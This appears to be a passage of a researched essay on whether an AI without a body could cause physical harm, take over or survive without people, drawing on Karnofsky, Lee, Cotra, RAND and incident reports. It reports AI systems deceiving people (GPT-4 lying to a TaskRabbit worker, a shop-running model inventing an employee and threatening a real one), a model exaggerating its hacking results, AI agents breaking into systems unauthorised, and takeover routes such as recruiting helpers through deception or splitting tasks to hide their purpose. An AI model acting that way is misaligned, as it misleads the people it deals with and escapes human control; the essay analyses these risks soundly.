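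copies running for one year = T / (c · Y)

Here T is the number of calculations used in training, c is the number one copy uses per second, and Y is the number of seconds in a year, about 32 million. Karnofsky takes T as 10³⁰ and c as 10¹⁴, which gives roughly 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Even if each copy needed a hundred times more computing to do a person's work, there would still be 3 million.

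None of those copies has a body, so in Karnofsky's scenario they earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises. The allies rent buildings and servers for an "AI headquarters", which officially belongs to people and so might not attract attention. From there the AIs develop weapons, build robots and break into other computer systems until they can overpower everyone else. Karnofsky calls the details speculative. He also assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will cooperate with one another, and leaves the reasons to another essay.

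*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a future "powerful AI" that has no body but can use a computer to give people directions, order materials and control robots or laboratory equipment. Amodei expects such a system, but his description doesn't show that today's models can do these things well.

### Lee's reply

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, answered Karnofsky in 2023 in a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He supposed that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet whoever runs it. Workers will figure out that they are building killer robots, and some will tell the government. A remote island has no port or airport,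 and somebody will notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make many small arms, but a global war requires heavy equipment. Lee concluded that anyone who tried this without a state's backing would be noticed and stopped, though he allowed that an AI smarter than him might think of something he hadn't.

In a later discussion on Understanding AI, he added that much useful knowledge isn't written down. It is scattered among employees, some of whom couldn't put it into words. If a stranger keeps asking them oddly specific questions, their company will warn them not to answer. Physical testing also takes time. A million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody has to build and launch it to find out whether it works. One reader objected that engineers put up new skyscrapers without first seeing prototypes collapse. They can do this because people have been building skyscrapers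 for more than a century, while a new kind of weapon has no such history.

Lee's reply is strong against Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs have to defeat every army in the world, but much weaker against smaller harms such as arson or a blackout, which people can cause without a permit. As one of his readers pointed out, an AI could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities where it has no physical presence. Lee himself proposes keeping AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, so he accepts that an AI in charge of them would be dangerous.

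In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do as it tells them. Lee expects robots to need human help for decades, but he thinks this arrangement would be possible much sooner if people were willing. He concedes that the limit depends partly on what people will tolerate, and he hopes they wouldn't tolerate this.

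### Hiring people

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed people's work on a very small scale. For about a month in spring 2025, it ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. It couldn't move the goods itself, so it emailed requests to Andon Labs, the company behind Drone-Bench, whose staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

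That arrangement worked, but the business lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. But it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models had largely ended the loss-making weeks.

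The restockers in Project Vend had agreed to take part in an experiment, so their work doesn't show whether strangers would work for a program. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, comes closer to testing this. People list their skills and location, and an AI agent (a model that does tasks by operating other software) can search the listings, post a job and pay for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* gave holding a sign and collecting a parcel as typical jobs, and described the site as probably a joke.

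In the preprint *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come in through channels meant for software. That doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because a person can use those channels too. An account that appeared to belong to an AI agent had posted an urgent delivery job, but the researchers couldn't rule out a person behind it. A program that operates an ordinary web browser would have looked like a person, so the true number of jobs posted by software could be higher than 99.

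The 303 jobs on the site offered 12,049 places and drew 50,953 applications, about four for each place. But little of the work seems to have been done, since 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed had no record of any worker. Mehta and Deshkumar tried one job, following an Instagram page, and were never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

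Sign-ups also slowed after the first rush. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By July it was claiming more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). By those figures, it added less than half as many people in the months between as in the first two weeks. The company advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its own page. It is still operating, and its entry with the start-up investor Y Combinator lists an AI-managed laundromat among its projects.

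Some of the jobs were already abusive. The researchers found requests for fraudulent accounts, impersonation and fake social media activity, though none for violence. They later wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm. The site used no such screening. Workers also had no good way to know who was hiring them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels. JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person who can hire anyone, so a worker cheated by an AI may not know whom to sue.

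An AI can also lie to the people it hires. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers were operating the tools on the model's behalf, so the test is better evidence that it could deceive someone than that it could have done the whole task alone.

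People have already recruited strangers online to cause serious damage. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had been in contact with Russia's Wagner Group through the messaging app Telegram. A language model could have written the messages that recruit people like him. But British police caught the men, and a court jailed Earl for 17 years. Operation Spider's Web is a more worrying precedent, because the drivers apparently didn't know what was in their lorries and so had no chance to refuse.

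### Persuading them

Lee argued in 2023 that AI would be bad at recruiting because people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, and an AI "starts off with no friends". Newer evidence goes against him. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

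An AI may sometimes have human supporters from the start. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model was flattering its users out of habit, not trying to build a following.

But donating to charity is very different from committing a crime. Someone who gives £10 after a pleasant conversation has done nothing he would want to hide, and the study doesn't show how many people an AI could persuade to cut a cable. An AI that needs one particular engineer has to persuade that person, who may be careful and loyal, whereas an AI that needs any ten people can ask a great many. Suppose one person in 100,000 would agree to do something dangerous. Asking a million people would then produce ten recruits, but the other 999,990 could report the request. If the AI kept its requests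 vague enough to avoid suspicion, there would be fewer witnesses, but it would also learn less about who was really willing.

### Power stations and other machinery

Software can do physical damage directly where computers control machinery. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010. At Natanz in Iran, it damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. One American research institute estimated that it had disabled about 1,000 of them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, though neither has admitted this.

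The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took a core team of five to ten people about six months to build, not counting testers and managers. The New York Times reported that its makers first tested it on real centrifuges, which fits Lee's point about physical tests. The plant's control system wasn't connected to the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the program inside.

Russian military hackers caused two power cuts in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015 they cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies for up to six hours, after at least six months inside the companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. On 17 December 2016 the hackers used a more automated program, which needed less human work during the attack but did less harm. It shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut off about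 a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Later analysis suggested that the hackers had meant to damage equipment, which would have taken far longer to repair, but had made mistakes.

Short power cuts rarely kill many people, but long ones in cold weather can. When a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, some for days, the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. An attacker seeking a similar effect would have to keep the power off while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

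Attacks on ordinary office computers can cause physical harm too. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, one hospital trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death. The criminals wanted money and had no access to any medical machine.

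AI has begun to take over some of the human work in attacks like these. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each campaign. The model exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers still had to check its output.

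The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated seven-stage attack against an industrial plant. In results published in March 2026, the best models completed fewer than one and a half stages on average, and none got past three. By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished the exercise in some attempts. The simulation has no staff trying to stop the attack, which makes it easier than a real one, and no machinery that might behave unexpectedly. Even so, the models improved very quickly on a task that once took a team of specialists months.

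There is no publicly known case of an AI system damaging industrial machinery by itself. The first such damage involving AI will probably be caused by a group of people who use a model to do work that used to need experts. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation from the companies testing them, so a break-in no longer needs a person to order it. Moving from an office network to a power station's controls is harder, because the equipment varies from site to site, operators often separate the two networks, and staff can switch to manual control.

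### Other people's robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if very capable AI arrives when homes, warehouses and roads are full of robots. They say millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker, which might be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI that nobody controls. A hijacked robot vacuum can't do much harm, but a humanoid with strong hands could, because the abilities that make a robot worth buying also make it more dangerous when hijacked.

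An AI without a body could cause physical harm by taking control of machines remotely, which people have already done. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep's engine and brakes from miles away while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could have let an attack spread from one robot to others nearby. In February 2026 The Verge reported on a man who used an AI coding tool to write software for steering his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He found that he could also reach about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people, including their cameras. DJI fixed the flaw after he reported it.

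The vacuum case is close to what RAND warned about, because one person with AI help accidentally gained access to thousands of machines. The possible harm also depends on the machine, and a vacuum can be used to spy on a family but can't easily hurt them. The Jeep could have killed its driver, but the researchers who hacked it had spent a long time studying that model.

Vermeer and colleagues don't consider the danger inevitable. They think existing good practice for securing computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk "if properly applied", and that robots will do more good than harm in most settings. That condition matters, since a company that followed good practice wouldn't have left thousands of vacuums accessible to one customer. They propose limiting a robot's speed and strength to what its job requires, installing updates only by cable at approved charging stations, and keeping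 the most general AI out of robots' control systems.

Some of the proposals conflict. The RAND team would let robots receive wireless signals only from authorised sources, but would also require receivers for shutdown commands and keep-away warnings. Each receiver gives an attacker who can imitate an authorised source another way in. Drone makers face the same trade-off in deciding whether to fit a recall receiver. For a household robot, the shutdown receiver is probably worth having, because jamming is unlikely in a home.

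Their worst scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. The hijacked machines would only provide transport, so somebody would still have to make and load the explosives, as with any armed drone. Blocking roads needs no explosives, so that part of the scenario is much more believable.

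An AI would also have to keep control of the robots after people noticed. Most robots need charging within hours, and their owners can unplug the charger. The manufacturer can send a software fix, unless the AI controls the update system. A takeover of many robots would therefore be most dangerous in its first hours, before people respond.

A language model that controls a robot can itself be a weak point. Several studies have found that people can use prompts to get these robots to break their safety rules.

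### Laboratories

The suggestion that an AI might need only a few helpers and a biology laboratory is the hardest part of the argument to test, and success there would do the most harm. In an automated laboratory, computer-controlled machines carry out the experiments, but people still stock, calibrate and repair the equipment, clean up after it and decide which experiments may run. Contract laboratories do experiments for paying customers, and their staff can ask who a customer is and why they want the work done. Suppliers can ask the same questions before they ship anything. How carefully they do this varies.

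These requirements make the helpers more important than the phrase "a couple of assistants" implies. They would need skill, access and a willingness to help, and few people have all three. The AI's designs would also have to work after very few trials, an assumption Lee disputes with his rocket example. A much more capable AI might need fewer trials, but nobody knows how many fewer. There is no public record of an AI system causing harm through a laboratory, so this channel is conjecture.

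### Where people break the chain

Lee's claim that a large plot will be noticed can be put in a formula. If a plan needs n people, and each has a chance q of refusing and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each person involved has an independent 2% chance of exposing the plan. With 10 people, the plan stays secret 82% of the time. With 100, it stays secret 13% of the time, and with 1,000 the chance is practically zero. The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would need at least thousands of people before robots could replace them, so on these numbers the plan would fail.

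But q depends on how much each person can see. If an AI divides the work so that everyone does something harmless-looking, q might fall to 0.1%, and then a plan with 1,000 people has a 37% chance of staying secret. Researchers noticed this kind of division on RentAHuman, where workers see a task description and nothing about its purpose. The formula also overstates the chance of secrecy. It treats people as independent, though in reality workers compare notes, and it counts only the people who take part, though neighbours, banks and customs officers can notice things too.

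An AI without a body can currently cause physical harm only through small channels. Language models can hire people for errands, persuade them to give money and help hackers break into networks. Any of these could contribute to a death, as the cyberattack that disrupted London's blood tests did, and a plan that needs only two or three people may not include anyone who refuses. People have shown that they can take over thousands of simple robots, but no AI has been shown to do this, and no one was hurt. No one has demonstrated the abilities an AI would need to black out a city by itself, use a laboratory as a weapon or build a secret army. A secret army would also require thousands of people to keep quiet.

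The people in these chains can refuse only if they know there is a reason to. A courier who knows that a program hired him, and that nobody has checked what the parcel is for, has a reason to ask questions, but on RentAHuman his employer was labeled as human.

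## What would an AI need to keep going without people?

An AI that hires a courier depends on that person for one errand, but it needs far more people to keep it running, most of whom have never heard of it. Technicians replace the failed chips in its data centre, crews repair the power lines, and factories in several countries make the next generation of chips. If all of them stopped work, the AI would stop running too.

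An AI's dependence on people matters most for the largest harms. If it killed everyone, or enough people to bring down the power grid, it would lose its own power supply. Data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, but the tanks typically hold a few days' fuel at most, and somebody has to refill them. An AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goals would therefore work against those goals by killing the people who run the grid.

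An AI's dependence on people protects them only partly. It is no safeguard against a war or an epidemic that kills millions of people but leaves most power stations staffed. The system might also misjudge how long it could last alone, or place no value on its own survival. If it could complete its aim in an afternoon, it would lose nothing by stopping that evening. Researchers have trained some programs to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they won't resist shutdown. Those programs would also lack this reason to spare people, although they would have less reason to threaten them.

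### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a term for AI that no longer depends on people. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". She wanted a milestone that would be harder to argue about than "artificial general intelligence".

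Her definition requires an AI to have machines in place as well as ability. An AI might know how to repair a power station, but if people had always done the repairs and there were no robots on site, the AI would still lose its electricity once those people were gone.

An AI would first need to make repairs, because wires, cooling systems and buildings all decay. Suppose that 5% of a data centre's chips fail each year and nothing replaces them. The share still working after t years is 0.95ᵗ, which is 60% after ten years and 8% after fifty. Robots that could only make repairs would slow this decline but not stop it, so the AI would also have to make new chips. That means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers with some of the most complicated machines in the world, and building somewhere to house the finished chips.

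The AI population could at first grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit onto the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need more mines, factories and power stations. In the long run, it would also have to replace exhausted materials, cope with its own industrial pollution and prepare for rare events such as solar storms that damage power grids.

Cotra accepts that today's AI systems clearly can't keep going without people, but she thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries.

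The forecast depends on a sequence she set out in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up enormously, and the resulting systems learn new physical skills from far less data than current ones need. The main remaining work is then to build enough machines for them to operate. She also expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can, so regulation and habit would add no more than a couple of years. Someone who doubts that automated research would speed up progress that much has little reason to accept the ten-year estimate.

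The same post uses farming to show how much machines still depend on people. Farmers would lose well over 90% of their yield if they swapped combine harvesters and seed drills for medieval tools, but if people stopped farming altogether, output would fall to zero. According to Cotra, every major sector of the economy has always depended on people in this way. She calls the first point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves "adequacy", and she thinks AI research is close to it but chip and power production are not.

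### Sidewalk robots and self-driving cars

Timothy B. Lee, who doubted that an AI could build a robot army in secret, debated the idea with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's confidence comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Spreading further required no hardware breakthrough, and he suspects the obstacles were reliability, the cost of human maintenance and thin profits.

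Self-driving cars took a similar course. About ten years ago, he recalled, the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of situations correctly. People tried to extrapolate how long it would take to reach 99.99%, but nobody could predict it. The technology now works, but Waymo still needs years to build cars and win approval in each city.

Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability cuts failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. This matters even more for a machine working alone than for a taxi. Suppose the robots in a power station do 1,000 jobs a day and get stuck on 1% of them. People on site could clear those ten stuck jobs each day, but without them 300 unfinished jobs would pile up in a month, and some of those would be repairs to the robots themselves.

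Cotra, by contrast, thinks software was the main thing holding the cars back, and software is the part of AI that has improved fastest. If software is also what limits robots, they could become useful quickly once it improves.

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

People disagree about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Lee pointed to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors needed to collect training data for touch. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as driverless cars use lasers.

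Some evidence favours Cotra. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University built a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, and it could cook a meal when a person steered it. The same hardware could do far less under a program's control, so the software was the limit. In the simulated humanoid test that Laurente-Ticong described, all nine language models controlled the same virtual body, with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Their scores ranged from 29.1 to 71, so switching from the worst model to the best more than doubled the score. Yet all nine were bad at grasping objects, and a simulation is a poor guide to how robots would handle real friction, worn parts or soft objects. Better software would probably make existing robots much more useful, but it is unclear whether it would make them good enough to repair one another.

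Durability is a harder problem for Cotra. A human body can work for decades and heals most small injuries. Lee described a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If a population of machines needs R robots in service, and each lasts L years, it has to replace or rebuild

R / L robots a year

Keeping 10 million robots running would take 1 million replacements a year if each robot lasted ten years, and 520 million if each lasted a week. In the second case, most of the robots would be making other robots. Lee would therefore watch repair costs as closely as dexterity.

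Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots. Very capable systems could instead direct laboratory research towards tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it might take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so there is no trend to extrapolate. This part of Cotra's forecast depends entirely on how quickly an AI far cleverer than people could invent things.

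### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent faults on particular machines, and much of that knowledge isn't in any manual. An AI that had read everything on the internet would lack that unwritten knowledge too.

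Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems to do this work before any such disappearance, because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted the profits. He said most routine tasks in a chip plant are probably automated already, and if people aren't slowing the machines down, replacing them saves only their wages. Collier objected that a shortage of trained people has made it hard to build chip plants in the United States, and Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed supply.

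Cotra's case is fairly strong for chip plants, since so much money depends on them. It is weaker for the small companies that supply them with valves, solvents and gaskets. Few investors will pay to train an AI on each of those jobs, and she relies on robots general enough to do them all, which don't exist yet.

The debate also produced a number that researchers could track: how many people it takes to sustain AI systems. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. She can imagine that falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee can't, because the jobs are spread all over the world. If a plant needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. Cotra would worry long before the number reached zero, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could conceivably find that many willing helpers,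 or force them, whereas one that needed tens of millions would require something close to a functioning society.

### How many robots are there?

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots working in factories worldwide in 2024, and factories installed 542,000 that year. Most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat one job.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025, and its competitor IDC put the figure nearer 18,000. Even the higher estimate is less than one humanoid for every 250 industrial robots in service. For 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast more than 50,000, roughly three or four times the 2025 total. Forecasts for a young industry are often too high, and shipments don't show whether the robots do useful work. Lee said that a rapid rise in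 humanoid numbers would be a sign that he was wrong.

The speed of robots affects how many a self-sufficient population would need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do the same task, though they can work about 20 hours a day. In a day, one robot therefore does as much as a person does in two to seven hours, so replacing a worker on an eight-hour shift would take 1.2 to 4 robots. If 10 million of the people who sustain AI do physical work, replacing them would take 12 to 40 million robots, assuming robots could do every job.

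If robot production doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, it would pass 13 million a year in 2035, with about 27 million built in total. So Cotra's ten-year estimate isn't absurd on numbers alone. But if production doubled only every three years, makers would build about 130,000 robots in 2035, about a hundredth as many. The 27 million total also assumes that every robot still works. Epoch AI adds that most demonstrations show robots tuned to one task in one place, and cautions against assuming they can do it elsewhere.

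### What robots can do, and at what price

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is the broadest measurement of what robots can do. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, a category much wider than humanoids. It covers about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 American occupations. Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours, and robots can do about three-quarters of that work, or 34% of all working hours.

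Most of that work is possible only in surroundings that suit the robot, as El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) sets out:

| Where today's robots can do the task | Share of US physical work |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 26.3% |
| Only in a place built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| In less controlled places, from tidy warehouses to public streets | 23.9% |

Taxi driving ranked as the most exposed occupation. Nursing and general repair were among the least exposed, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled places. A population of machines on its own could do without taxis and nurses, but its survival would depend on repair more than on almost anything else.

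Anthropic estimates that the amount of physical work robots can't do has shrunk by roughly 2% a year. At that pace, the 26.3% they can't do today would still be about 21.5% after ten years. Cotra's forecast depends on much faster progress, which she expects AI-driven research to bring about.

Robots can do many more job tasks than they can do at a competitive cost, which is only 0.3% of them. According to El Español, a robot that does a hand packer's work costs $45,400 a year, against $49,000 for the person, while automating the work of welders, cleaners or dishwashers costs about four to six times as much as hiring someone. Welders are hard to replace mainly because they also move large parts, climb ladders and check the finished work (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*).

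If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, Anthropic expects the competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10%. Prices would fall by about 70% in that time. At 10% a year, the same fall would take only about 12 years, so the estimate depends heavily on how fast prices drop. Cheap, mass-produced humanoids could make the wait much shorter, but a further 20% drop in price would raise the share only to 0.8%.

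The cost of robots affects whether an AI could become self-sufficient, even though wages would mean nothing to machines in a world without people. The robots have to be in place by the day they are needed, and until then people decide how many to buy. A factory owner who can hire a cleaner for a quarter of the price of a robot will hire the cleaner, and the AI will still depend on the cleaner.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

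Michael Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's study of hijacked robots, led another RAND team that asked whether an AI could cause human extinction. He described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count as extinction.

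The researchers considered three routes to human extinction. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They found a pandemic from engineered pathogens to be a plausible threat, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand of them could eventually revive the species, and isolated communities would close themselves off. The third route, heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to produce a few hundred million tonnes of them without international monitors stopping it.

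From these cases Vermeer derives four things that an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support, because survivors would remain after society had collapsed.

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. He says extinction would be "very hard" to cause, though not completely out of the question, and he thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits.

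The last requirement is a weaker form of Cotra's milestone. An AI that only had to outlive the last survivors could manage with stockpiled parts and ageing chips for some years, whereas Cotra's AI has to sustain itself and grow indefinitely. Vermeer's AI would still need working machines all over the world when nobody was left to repair the roads or the grid.

Critics who work on extinction risk replied that the study had measured the wrong thing. A conqueror rarely kills everyone. In May 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The critics argued that an AI that had gained control of humanity in a comparable way could then cause extinction by any means, with no deadline. They also objected that a system much cleverer than the researchers wouldn't confine itself to the three methods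 the researchers had thought of.

The difficulty of killing everyone isn't necessarily reassuring, because an AI that still needed people would do better to rule them than to kill them. It could make them run the power stations and build the machines that would one day replace them as workers.

But the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, which may be the hardest part. The bombing worked because a large German army was already inside the country and could credibly threaten more. Germany then needed troops, police and cooperative Dutch officials to hold the country, and lost it after five years, when foreign armies drove it back. An AI that controlled every country would face no foreign armies, but it would still need substitutes for the troops, police and officials, and having no deadline wouldn't help it if it lost power.

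### Handing over the machines by choice

If people gave an AI their armies and factories, it wouldn't have to conquer anyone. They would do so because of ordinary competition. A company will want to cut its night staff if a rival runs a cheaper plant without any, and a general whose drones wait for human approval will worry about an enemy whose drones don't. According to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, the speed of war may come to require fully autonomous systems.

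Planned Obsolescence describes two stages after adequacy. Cotra calls the first parity, when removing the AI from an industry would hurt output more than removing all the people. At the second, supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program. Once machines reach supremacy in making chips, power and robots, she expects them to beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, including fighting. Every country would then rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. She expects this to happen well after the first self-sufficient AI.

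That process doesn't require any program to deceive anyone. One expert who answered a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, distinguished a sudden "rogue AI" event from a slow loss of human influence, and considered extinction by one path or the other more likely than not. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the slow version in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if each machine did exactly what its owner asked.

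There are reasons to think this will be slow. Robots are too expensive for most work, and Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, so people in almost every plant would still have some power to refuse. But armies have reasons to automate besides saving on wages. Ukraine bought ground robots by the thousand because sending soldiers was too dangerous, and a country that feared losing a war might automate its arms factories long before furniture makers saw a reason to automate theirs.

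A handover also becomes harder to reverse as people lose the skills to do the work. Ukraine recovered quickly from the 2015 blackout because its engineers could still work the switches by hand. A power company that had dismissed those engineers ten years earlier would have had nobody to do this. Keeping them means paying people for work that software normally does better, and a company under pressure to cut costs will find that expense hard to justify before an emergency.
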